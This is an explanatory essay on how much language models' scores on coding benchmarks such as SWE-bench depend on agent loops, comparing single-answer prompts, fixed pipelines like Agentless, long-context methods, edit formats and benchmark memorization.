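# How Much Coding and Research Performance Depends on Agentic Iteration

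## From a single answer to an agent loop

A large language model takes text as input and produces text in reply. A programmer can use one to fix a bug in several ways. The simplest is to paste in the bug report and take the first reply, a single answer. Another is a fixed pipeline, a program that sends the model a series of prepared questions and passes each reply to the next step. A third is an agent loop, in which the programmer connects the model to a computer and lets the model's output determine each step. The model opens a file, reads it, changes a line, perhaps runs the code, and continues until it ends the task or its budget runs out. One action together with its result is a turn. The software around the model, which supplies the prompts, the tools and the loop or pipeline, is called a scaffold or harness.

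Agent loops produce the best coding scores of 2026, far above anything researchers got from single answers in 2023. Models also improved enormously over those years, so the loop explains only part of the gain. Even with the same model, moving from a single answer to a loop changes several things at once. The model can look at more of the code, uses more computation, chooses its own next step, and may learn from running what it wrote. When an agent beats a single answer, one or more of these changes could be responsible. Much of the evidence comes from the benchmark SWE-bench. For longer work, it comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and from estimates of the length of task that models can complete.

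### How a SWE-bench task works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. Developers submit fixes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded cases where no test went from failing to passing, or where the software would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

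For each task, the model gets the issue text and a snapshot of the repository (all the project's files) from just before the fix. It must return a patch, a file specifying which lines to change and how. The model does not see the human fix or its tests. A grading program then applies the patch and runs both the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and the tests that passed all along and should still pass. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the patch passes both groups of tests, with no partial credit. Much of the difficulty comes from size, since the average issue is 195 words long and the average human fix is 33 lines, in a repository of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code.

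SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained bug fixes, which Jimenez and colleagues selected to make testing cheaper and less daunting. SWE-bench Verified is a later subset of 500 tasks, screened for quality. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, looking for vague issue texts and for tests that would reject a correct fix. OpenAI removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of those reviewed. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates that about 90% of the Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and finds that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

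In 2023, the best single answers, from Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench set. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in the same simple agent loop. Vals AI, which tests models, has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

Some of that 97% probably comes from memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, while Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10% the year before. A model at 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that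 the engineers judged extremely difficult or impossible. The engineers may have been too strict, but OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the human fix for certain tasks, which suggests they were trained on the answers. A model that remembers a fix can write it without opening the repository, so memorization probably helps single answers more than it helps agents, and makes the loop look less useful than it would be on unfamiliar code.

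The obvious replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also has problems. OpenAI at first recommended this newer set of longer tasks, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

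### One bug in five set-ups

OpenAI uses a short bug report as an example of a good Verified task. It concerns `kernS`, a function in the Python algebra library SymPy that turns a formula typed as text into a symbolic expression. The function crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report consists of three lines of code that trigger the crash, the line where it happens (`hit = kern in s`) and Python's error message that the variable `kern` has no value yet. So some path through the function must skip the step that gives `kern` its value. The hidden test checks that `kernS` turns this same text into the right expression.

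In the simplest set-up, a program puts the issue text and some code into one prompt, and the model replies with a patch without writing out any reasoning first. Jimenez and colleagues built their prompts in roughly this way, from instructions, the issue, an example patch and the files that a keyword search found. The `kernS` report names the faulty module in its first line, so a search has a good chance of finding the right file. If the search misses it, the model has to patch code that it cannot see. The model also gets no feedback on its mistakes. More than half of the patches that Claude 2 wrote for the full benchmark could not be applied to the files they were meant to change, so they failed before any test ran.

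Written reasoning gives the model more computation before it commits to a patch. The model can trace `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, find the branch that leaves `kern` without a value, and compare possible repairs. But this reasoning adds no new facts about the repository, so the model still lacks any file that was missing from the prompt.

Unlike a single answer, a fixed pipeline calls the model several times, in an order the programmer sets, and the model's earlier replies determine what it reads next. The program might show the model a list of the repository's files and ask which look relevant, then show it those files and ask which functions to change, then ask for several patches and pick one. Agentless is a well-known system of this kind. Choosing what to read helps with localization, which means finding the files and lines that must change. But if the model reads `kernS` and needs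 to know which other functions call `kernS`, and the pipeline has no step for that, the model has to guess. Some pipelines also run tests at a point the program sets, so the five set-ups don't form a strict sequence in which each includes the one before.

In an agent loop with tools to read and edit files, the model chooses each step. It can search the repository for `kernS`, open the file, follow the function's callers if they look important, make the change and reread the result. When an edit fails to apply, the tool returns an error and the model can try again, which would have let many of Claude 2's failed patches apply. The model still has to work out by reasoning whether the repaired function gives the right expression.

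If the model can run code, it can reproduce the bug and test its fix. It runs the three lines from the bug report and gets the same crash, changes the function, then runs them again and gets an expression instead of the error. It then runs SymPy's existing tests to check whether the change broke anything else. The information a model gets this way, from test results, error messages and measurements, is called execution feedback. For `kernS` this feedback is close to decisive, because the example in the bug report is nearly the same as the hidden test. On some other tasks, running code can't reveal what the hidden test requires. OpenAI describes one from the original benchmark, in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where the test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the model never sees.

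The software for such a loop can be very small. In July 2025 the maintainers of SWE-bench reported 65% on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python. They now compare models in a loop whose only tool is a bash shell, the standard command line. For its *SWE-bench Verified* scores, the research organisation Epoch AI gives the model a shell and two editing tools, and after each turn reminds it how much of its token budget is left (a token is a word or a piece of one). Epoch AI also cuts off the network and deletes the project's later history from the repository, so that the agent can't look up the human fix by running commands.

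### Measuring what the loop is worth

The performance loss is the score in an agent loop minus the score in a more restricted set-up, with the same model and the same tasks. Write A for the agent's resolve rate and R for the restricted one. The loss is then A − R in percentage points, or (A − R)/A as a share of the agent's score. The two can leave quite different impressions, as in this invented example of one model on two sets of tasks:

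| Invented tasks | Agent loop | Single answer | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixes | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% |
| Long fixes | 20% | 2% | 18 | 90% |

The loop adds more percentage points on short fixes, where it resolves 30 more issues in every hundred than single answers do. But it accounts for a far larger share of the agent's successes on long fixes, because single answers resolve two-thirds as many issues as the agent on short fixes and only a tenth as many on long ones. The point gain is more useful for estimating how many extra bugs an agent will fix, and the share is more useful for judging whether the model could do this kind of work at all without the loop. The share is less reliable when the agent itself scores low. If an agent resolves 2% of Verified and a single answer resolves 1%, the loop accounts for half the agent's score,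 but that half is only five issues.

Published figures can make the loss look very large. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7%, with an early scaffold that retrieved some files into the prompt, to 28.3% with CodeR, a more elaborate system. That gap of 25.6 points, or 90% of the higher score, is good evidence that the scaffold matters. It does little to explain why, since the two systems differ in how they find code, their prompts and tools, and how much computation they use.

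### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference to the loop, or to one part of it, a researcher has to keep the model, the tasks and the token budget the same. The budget matters because agents use many tokens, and a model with more tokens can reason longer or try more often whether or not it works in a loop. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 512,000. Jimenez and colleagues limited the retrieved code in their prompts to between 13,000 and 50,000 tokens.

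It is hard to give a single answer and an agent loop equal token budgets, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. The total number of tokens grows with roughly the square of the number of turns, and much of the text is repeated. Epoch AI therefore limits new text to 2 million tokens and text the system has already stored to 20 million. A researcher who matches total tokens will give the single answer a very different allowance from one who matches only newly written tokens. One way to use a large allowance without a loop is to draw many independent answers and keep the best, but a person or program must then identify the best one.

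Few public leaderboards try to hold all this constant. The SWE-bench maintainers say their main list for Verified mixes simple agent loops, retrieval systems, and systems that make several attempts and review them. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard at least plots each agent's score against its token cost. Even a list for a single scaffold can shift over time. The SWE-bench maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because the newer version changed how the model issues commands. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, but the totals don't show which change was responsible. Differences in the task list seem to matter much less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and calculates that the same omission would lower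 GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Changing only the agent loop can move a model's score by several points. Vals AI lists GPT 5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent (at an average cost of $1.36 per task), 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex ($0.65) and 76.2% in an agent from the company Factory ($1.13). So when one scaffold scores five or six points below another that is built differently, the features it lacks may not be the cause.

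A cleaner test removes one thing from a scaffold, such as the tool that runs code, and keeps the rest the same. Even then, a model's training can affect the result. Brand and Denain point out that developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than for others, and that some models often failed tasks in Epoch AI's earlier set-up because they did not call the tools at all. A model trained to work with a shell may do badly without one partly because it cannot run code and see the results, and partly because it has had little practice working any other way.

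## Finding the relevant code

Most SWE-bench repositories are too long for a single prompt, so a person or a program has to choose which code to show a model that answers only once. Researchers have included the results of a keyword search, the files that the human fix changed, or as much of the repository as fits. If a model given a well-chosen prompt does as well as an agent, then much of what iteration provides is access to the code.

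### Keyword search and supplied files

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues searched each repository with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents against a query. A file scores points for each word it shares with the issue text. Rare words count for more, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long files are penalized so that length alone doesn't raise their scores. A program then copied files into the prompt, best match first, up to one of three length limits.

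Raising the limit increased recall, the share of the files in the human fix that reached the prompt. The table shows recall alongside the resolve rates of Claude 2 and SWE-Llama 13b, an open model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for this kind of task.

| Prompt limit (tokens) | Recall | Claude 2 resolved | SWE-Llama 13b resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.6% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 | 44.4% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
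| 50,000 | 51.1% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

Recall rose by more than 20 points, but the number of issues Claude 2 resolved fell from about 45 to 28 out of 2,294. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models could not pick out the faulty lines among so much irrelevant code. The search was also unreliable. At 27,000 tokens, it found every needed file for about 40% of issues and none for almost half.

To see what a perfect search would be worth, Jimenez and colleagues also gave the models exactly the files that the human fix had changed. Claude 2 then resolved 4.8%. When they cut those files down to the changed lines and 15 lines on either side, which all but points to the place to edit, it resolved 5.9%. Even then about a third of its patches would not apply, and of those that did, only about one in eleven passed the tests. So finding the code was a real obstacle in 2023, but Claude 2 usually wrote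 the wrong fix even when it had the right code. (Supplied files are not quite a perfect search, since a fix can depend on code in files that it leaves unchanged.)

### Loading the whole repository

By 2025 some models accepted prompts of a million tokens or more. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Putting It All into Context* that an agent has nothing to discover in a SWE-bench task, because the whole repository is available from the start. They reasoned that a model that accepts a long enough prompt could search the code within that prompt. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which takes 2 million tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which takes 1 million.

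The method starts by compressing the repository. The model ranks files and folders by relevance, using only the issue and the directory tree. A program strips out comments, documentation strings, tests and everything that isn't Python, then adds files in the model's order until the prompt is full. Stripping raises the share of issues whose repository fits into 2 million tokens from 21.2% to 85.0%. For the rest, the program drops the lowest-ranked files. Recall after compression was 98.8%.

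Everything else happens in one call, in which the model works out which code is relevant, copies that code into its reply, reasons about the bug and writes the fix. Jiang and colleagues call the copying code restatement. They include it because models tend to overlook material deep inside a long prompt, and restating a function puts its text right next to the place where the model writes the repair. The model writes the repair as search-and-replace edits, which give the lines to remove followed by their replacements.

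For their main results, Jiang and colleagues drew eight such answers per issue and submitted one. They chose it by running the project's existing tests and tests the model wrote to reproduce the bug, and by taking the most common patch. They compared Agentless, which is the fixed pipeline, with CodeAct, an agent loop from the open-source OpenHands project.

| Model that wrote the fix | Long prompt | Agentless | CodeAct loop |
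|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% | 45.2% | 58.0% |

Claude's prompt could not hold a whole repository, so in the last row Gemini 1.5 Pro read the repository and passed six files to Claude. Taken at face value, giving up the loop raised the scores of both Gemini models (by 4.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro) and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 9.4 points, or 16% of the agent's score.

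The comparison favors the long prompt in two ways. The long prompt got eight attempts and a round of testing, while CodeAct got one attempt. CodeAct also ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro without any adjustment. Agentless scored only 11.0% with that model until Jiang and colleagues fixed the steps that misread Gemini's replies, so CodeAct's 18.8% may partly reflect a poor fit between scaffold and model. The Claude row is probably a better guide to what a good loop adds, because CodeAct worked well with that model.

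A separate run on 100 issues did not use tests to pick the patch, so it is closer to a true single answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 51%. With 100 issues, the margin of error is about ten points either way, but 51% is still about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in the agentic loop.

On the same sample, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 32% to 9% without the instruction to reason in writing. It scored 28% without the restatement step and 27% with comments and documentation left in. In million-token prompts, it scored 32% with the needed files at the front, 28% with them in random places, and 26% with them at the end. The drop to 9% is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences could be.

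Reading everything cost an average of $2.60 per issue, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Storing a repository that many questions share could reduce the cost to about $0.73.

### No fixes at 64,000 tokens

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, got a very different result on the same benchmark. In mini-SWE-agent, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of 100 Verified issues. They then built a single 64,000-token prompt for each of the same issues. BM25 supplied most of the code, and they added any file in the human fix that it had missed, so every prompt contained all the files that had to change. With these prompts, GPT-5-nano resolved none of the issues, and Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model from Alibaba, resolved 7%.

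For GPT-5-nano, that is a loss of 31 points, or 100% of the agent's score. Raju and colleagues did not run Qwen3-Coder-30B in the loop, so there is no equivalent figure for it.

Raju and colleagues found that many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers, and others were aimed at files that did not exist. The agents' runs mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and the successful ones were shorter than the failures. From this they concluded that the loop works by cutting a problem into short pieces, and that current models cannot reason over a long prompt. They acknowledge that long runs may fail more often just because hard issues take longer.

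### Why the two studies disagree

The models in the second study were weaker, and weaker models also did worse with the long-prompt method. On the 100-issue sample, Gemini 2.0 Flash resolved 24% and the open model MiniMax-Text-01 resolved 15%. But weakness alone doesn't easily explain a score of zero. GPT-5-nano resolved 31% in mini-SWE-agent, more than the 18.8% Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved in CodeAct, and Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% in single answers. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-5-nano is too weak to fix anything.

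Prompt length can't explain the gap either, since the prompts that worked averaged about 1.4 million tokens, more than twenty times the length of the ones that failed. Longer prompts do seem to hurt performance in general. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) gave models the files that needed changing, padded the prompt with random files from the same repository, and asked for a patch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 29% of issues at 32,000 tokens and 3% at 256,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved between 22% and 25% up to 256,000 tokens, then dropped to 12% at 512,000 and 7% at a million. Each length used a different set of 100 issues, so some of the decline may come from harder issues in bigger repositories.

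These results also rule out length as the main cause. At a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 5% of issues in Rando and colleagues' tests and between 26% and 32% in Jiang and colleagues' tests, depending on where the needed files appeared in the input. The two sets of tests used different issues, instructions and answer formats.

The missing instruction to reason in writing might alone explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's low score, since the model's score fell to 9% without that instruction in the other study. It is a poor explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score, because that model reasons before answering by default and still scored 7% in one study and 51% in the other.

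The answer format is therefore a strong candidate for the cause. Rando et al. and Raju et al. both asked for a patch file. Each change in a patch file opens with a header such as `@@ -159,26 +159,37 @@`, which means the change covers 26 lines of the old file and 37 of the new one, starting at line 159 in both. The model has to write these counts before the lines themselves, and if the counts are wrong, the patch may not apply. GPT-5-nano produced this header for an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, and the patch beneath it was shorter than the header declared. A search-and-replace edit needs no line counts, because the model copies the old lines and a program finds them in the file.

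An odd result in LongCodeBench fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 72% to 80% of multiple-choice questions about repositories, including 80% at a million tokens, but resolved at most 2% of the issues at any context length. The older GPT-4o did no better on the questions but resolved up to 11% of the issues. A model that can follow a million tokens of code should be able to resolve more than 2%, but this is only a hint, because picking one of four answers is much easier than repairing code.

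In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing a stronger and newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in single answers. In early trials, seven of nine ordinary patch files failed to apply. Sam-Bodden then had the model write search-and-replace edits, which a program turned into a patch, and let it correct edits that did not match the file up to two times. After that, only one or two issues in each run ended with an empty patch.

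With the formatting problem nearly gone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 19 of 70 issues (27.1%) when it saw the needed files in full. These 70 are nearly all of the Verified issues whose human fix changes more than one file, so they are harder than average. When the model saw only the code that had to change, it resolved 25 (35.7%) with about a quarter of the tokens. The difference could be due to chance, although it resembles the 2023 result for shortened files. Repeating the same run with identical prompts and the model's randomness set to zero changed the outcome on 6 of the 70 issues.

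| Study | Model | Code in the prompt | Form of the answer | Resolved in a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jimenez and colleagues | Claude 2 | Needed files | Patch file | 4.8% of 2,294 |
| Rando and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Needed and random files, 1M tokens | Patch file | 5% of 100 |
| Rando and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Needed and random files, 1M tokens | Patch file | 7% of 100 |
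| Raju and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Needed and retrieved files, 64,000 tokens | Patch file | 0% of 100 |
| Raju and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Needed and retrieved files, 64,000 tokens | Patch file | 7% of 100 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Compressed repository, up to 2M tokens | Search and replace | 32% of 100 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compressed repository, up to 1M tokens | Search and replace | 51% of 100 |
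| Sam-Bodden | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needed files, about 25,000 tokens | Search and replace, with retries | 27% of 70 harder issues |

Every score above 10% in this table comes from search-and-replace edits. This doesn't show that the edit format caused the higher scores, because the studies that used such edits also had stronger models or better instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29% with patch files on short prompts. Replacing patch files can also lower scores. When Jimenez and colleagues had Claude 2 rewrite whole files instead, its score with supplied files fell from 4.8% to 2.2%. Still, I would expect GPT-5-nano to score above zero if someone repeated the test with search-and-replace edits.

 

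Part of GPT-5-nano's 31-point loss therefore comes from formatting patches. In mini-SWE-agent, the model edits files with shell commands and never has to count lines for a patch header. A program that turns search-and-replace edits into a patch removes most of this burden without an agent loop. Even with the right code and working edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed on roughly two-thirds of its issues. Sam-Bodden did not run an agent on those 70 issues, so how much Sonnet loses by working without one is unknown. None of these studies tests single answers from the models that lead the 2026 leaderboards.

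### How well agents search

Agents often miss relevant code when they search for it themselves. *ContextBench* (2026) had experienced developers mark the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues, both the code to read and the code to change, and then recorded what agents opened. On a subset of 500 tasks, GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent viewed 68% of the marked files and resolved 47% of the issues. In OpenHands, which has more tools, it viewed 73% of the files and resolved 49%. Agents also often opened the right code but failed to use it in the patch.

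Better search might still help agents. In a pilot with 45 tasks, *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) gave agents some files to start from. Agents that started from search results found the relevant files more accurately, and with less exploring, than agents that started from random files. Agents that started from the correct files did much better than both groups, so search has a lot of room to improve.

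Replacing code with summaries is a less promising way to fit more of a repository into a prompt. Sam-Bodden tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 45 questions about how certain classes behave, based on the projects' own tests. The model answered 27 correctly when given the source code and 4 when given a written summary, whether a large or a small model had written the summary. Unlike a model giving a single answer, an agent can open the source when a summary falls short.

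### Repositories the models have seen before

A model familiar with a project can find the faulty file without searching. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models an issue's text and the project's name, but no code or file list, and asked for the path of the faulty file. OpenAI's o3 named a file that the human fix changed for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

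Some issue texts mention a path or an import statement that reveals the file. With those issues excluded, o3 identified the right file for 70% of issues in Verified, 50% of mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 47% of issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. Reviewers screened the Verified issues for vagueness, so clearer texts could explain some of the difference. But o3 also did worse on newer issues from projects it evidently knew well, which suggests that it had seen some of the benchmark's own issues. Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the Verified issues, although a short passage may be easy to guess.

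Models can remember more about a task than which file to edit. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a Django task, the model returned the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. The 2023 models showed little sign of such memorization. When supplied with files, Claude 2 resolved similar shares of issues from before 2023 (4.87%) and later (4.23%).

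In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents benefit from familiarity with a repository. They disguised the Verified repositories without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions consistently (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote the code around the bug. Four models in mini-SWE-agent lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, on 300 issues chosen because models seemed to remember them best. When the researchers tested three models on each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the issues had almost no effect.

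The agents made up for some of the lost familiarity by exploring the repository. In the two models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, this exploration accounted for more than 80% of the extra actions. On one Django issue, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and ended with the same patch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which explored most, roughly doubled its actions and lost only 6 points.

To check whether the disguise simply makes the code harder to work with, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. That is too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result supports memory as the main explanation.

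A model giving a single answer can't explore the code, so disguised names should hurt its performance more than an agent's, at least when it has to choose the files. The long-prompt method of Jiang and colleagues is vulnerable to this because it ranks files from the issue and the directory tree alone, much like the test that o3 did so well on. Supplying the needed files removes the risk of choosing the wrong ones, but the model can still benefit from remembering the fix. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports, however, that a memorized patch fails when the model misjudges where the faulty code is, and that 49 of the 61 issues the models resolved needed changes to only one file. Chen and colleagues tested only agents, so how much disguised code lowers the performance of single answers remains unmeasured.

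## Fixed pipelines compared with agent loops

A fixed pipeline can give a model much of what an agent has, but the model can't choose its next step or return to an earlier one. Comparing the same model in a pipeline and in an agent loop is therefore the closest available test of what a model gains by choosing its next step.

### Agentless on one issue

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) asked whether coding models needed to act as agents. It argued that the models of the time used tools clumsily, struggled when they had too many possible actions, and made mistakes that carried over into later steps. Its alternative has three phases: localization, repair and patch validation.

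One of their examples concerns sqlfluff, a program that checks the style of SQL database queries. Under its rule L060, users should write `COALESCE` instead of the similar functions `IFNULL` and `NVL`. The issue is a request for a warning that names whichever function the user wrote.

Localization narrows the repository down in three steps. First, the model reads the issue and the directory tree and lists the files most likely to need a change. A separate search looks for code similar in meaning to the issue text, and the program combines the two results into a list of three files. Next, the model sees a skeleton of those files, mostly class and function headers, and picks the parts worth reading. For the sqlfluff issue, these should include the code for rule L060. Finally, the model reads those parts in full and names the places to edit. The program runs this last step four times, producing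 four sets of locations.

In the repair phase, the model sees each set of locations with ten lines of code on either side and writes ten search-and-replace patches for it. The four sets give 40 candidate patches for each issue.

Validation chooses one of the 40 candidates. The model first writes 40 versions of a test that should reproduce the problem. The example test for sqlfluff checks a query that contains both functions and expects two warnings, one naming `IFNULL` and one naming `NVL`. It prints "Issue resolved" if the warnings are right and "Issue reproduced" if they are wrong. The program runs every version of the test on the unchanged code, discards those that fail to reproduce the problem, and keeps the most common of the rest.

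The program then runs the project's existing tests on all 40 patches, leaving out tests that the model has flagged because a correct fix might break them. It keeps the patches with the fewest failures, and from these it keeps the ones that make the new test print "Issue resolved". If no patch does, it ignores the new test. It then picks the most common remaining patch, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

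Agentless therefore runs a lot of code, but the model never receives the results for its patches. If all 40 change the wrong function, the model can't open another file and try again. Localization errors are common. The selected code included every place the human fix changed for 82% of issues after the first step, 58% after the second and about half after the third. A correct fix can sometimes change different code, but most of these errors probably leave the issue unsolved.

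The new tests are also unreliable. Xia and colleagues got a test that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, but only 94 of those tests printed "Issue resolved" with the human fix applied. The tests still helped in choosing a patch: Agentless resolved 77 issues when it took the most common patch without testing, 81 when it also used the existing tests, and 96 when it added the new ones.

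### Ahead of the open-source agents of 2024

The first version of Agentless, in July 2024, resolved 27.33% of SWE-bench Lite at an average of $0.34 per issue. The version described above followed in October and resolved 32.00% at $0.70 per issue, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. No open-source agent in the comparison resolved more. SWE-agent, which uses an agent loop, resolved 18.33% with the same model at $2.53 per issue.

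The gap was similar on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4o resolved 38.8% of issues in Agentless, a fixed pipeline, and 23.2% in SWE-agent, an agent loop. Giving up the loop thus raised the score by 15.6 points. The freedom to explore didn't help GPT-4o find the bug either. On SWE-bench Lite, its patches covered the right files for 69.7% of issues in Agentless and 58.3% in SWE-agent.

Eight closed-source systems beat Agentless on SWE-bench Lite, with a top score of 43.00%. Their developers mostly published only the finished patches, so it is hard to tell why they scored higher, and one of the eight was built on Agentless. The closed-source agents had a clear advantage on issues that gave no hint of where the bug was. Xia and colleagues attributed this to better tools for searching code, and searching is where a model's freedom to follow up what it finds should help most.

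### Later models in pipelines and loops

Pipeline scores kept rising for about a year. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results on SWE-bench Verified for pipelines that generate 40 patches and 40 tests per issue. OpenAI's o1 resolved 48.9% of issues, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 49.2% and a later version 57.6%. Yang and colleagues' own model scored highest, at 60.4%.

Scores in loops rose faster. In the same paper's list of single attempts by agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 62.3%, OpenAI's o3 69.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 72.7% and GPT-5 74.9%. Most models appear in only one of the two lists, so better models may account for much of the difference. Three models with scores in both set-ups give a better idea of what changed:

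| Model | Agentless | Agent loop | Performance loss (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% | −15.6 | Xia and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 49.0% | −1.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2% | 58.0% | 12.8 | Jiang and colleagues |

The agent loops and exact settings differ between rows, and the pipeline's 40 candidate patches give it an advantage over an agent's single attempt. Even so, the agents' move from 15.6 points behind the pipeline to 12.8 points ahead is a large change. Xia and colleagues' criticisms of agents were fair for GPT-4o but out of date within a year.

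By October 2026, six models averaged 69.2% in plain SWE-agent, according to *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), and the best models in mini-SWE-agent had passed 96%. None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model with Agentless, so the gap between fixed pipelines and agent loops is unknown for current models.

### Where the pipeline falls behind

Most fixes in SWE-bench Verified are short changes to one Python file, which suits a fixed pipeline. Researchers at ByteDance built *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) to cover other languages, with 1,632 issues in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. They ran nine models in adapted versions of Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on these issues and on the Python issues of SWE-bench Verified. Because tests are awkward to run across so many languages, they removed the validation phase from Agentless. This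 left the pipeline unable to run code, so any lead the agent loops have over it includes the benefit of running code.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest agent of the nine:

| Language | Issues | Agentless, no tests | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% |
| Java | 128 | 14.1% | 23.4% | 21.9% |
| TypeScript | 224 | 3.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
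| Go | 428 | 5.8% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Rust | 239 | 5.4% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| C | 128 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| C++ | 129 | 3.1% | 11.6% | 14.7% |

Across the seven languages other than Python, these percentages amount to 78 issues resolved by the pipeline, 137 by SWE-agent and 151 by OpenHands. The pipeline scores 4.5 points lower than OpenHands, a gap equal to 48% of OpenHands' score. On Python the gap is 7.6 points, but that is only 15% of OpenHands' score.

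The pipeline fell further behind the agents, in relative terms, on harder work. Annotators expected 608 of the non-Python issues to take a developer more than an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 5 of them in the pipeline, 17 in SWE-agent and 19 in OpenHands. The relative gap was also larger for new features, where the pipeline succeeded on 10 and OpenHands on 29, than for bug fixes and improvements to existing features, where the totals were 68 and 122. These are small numbers, and the 45 hardest Python issues don't fit the pattern, since the pipeline and OpenHands each resolved five.

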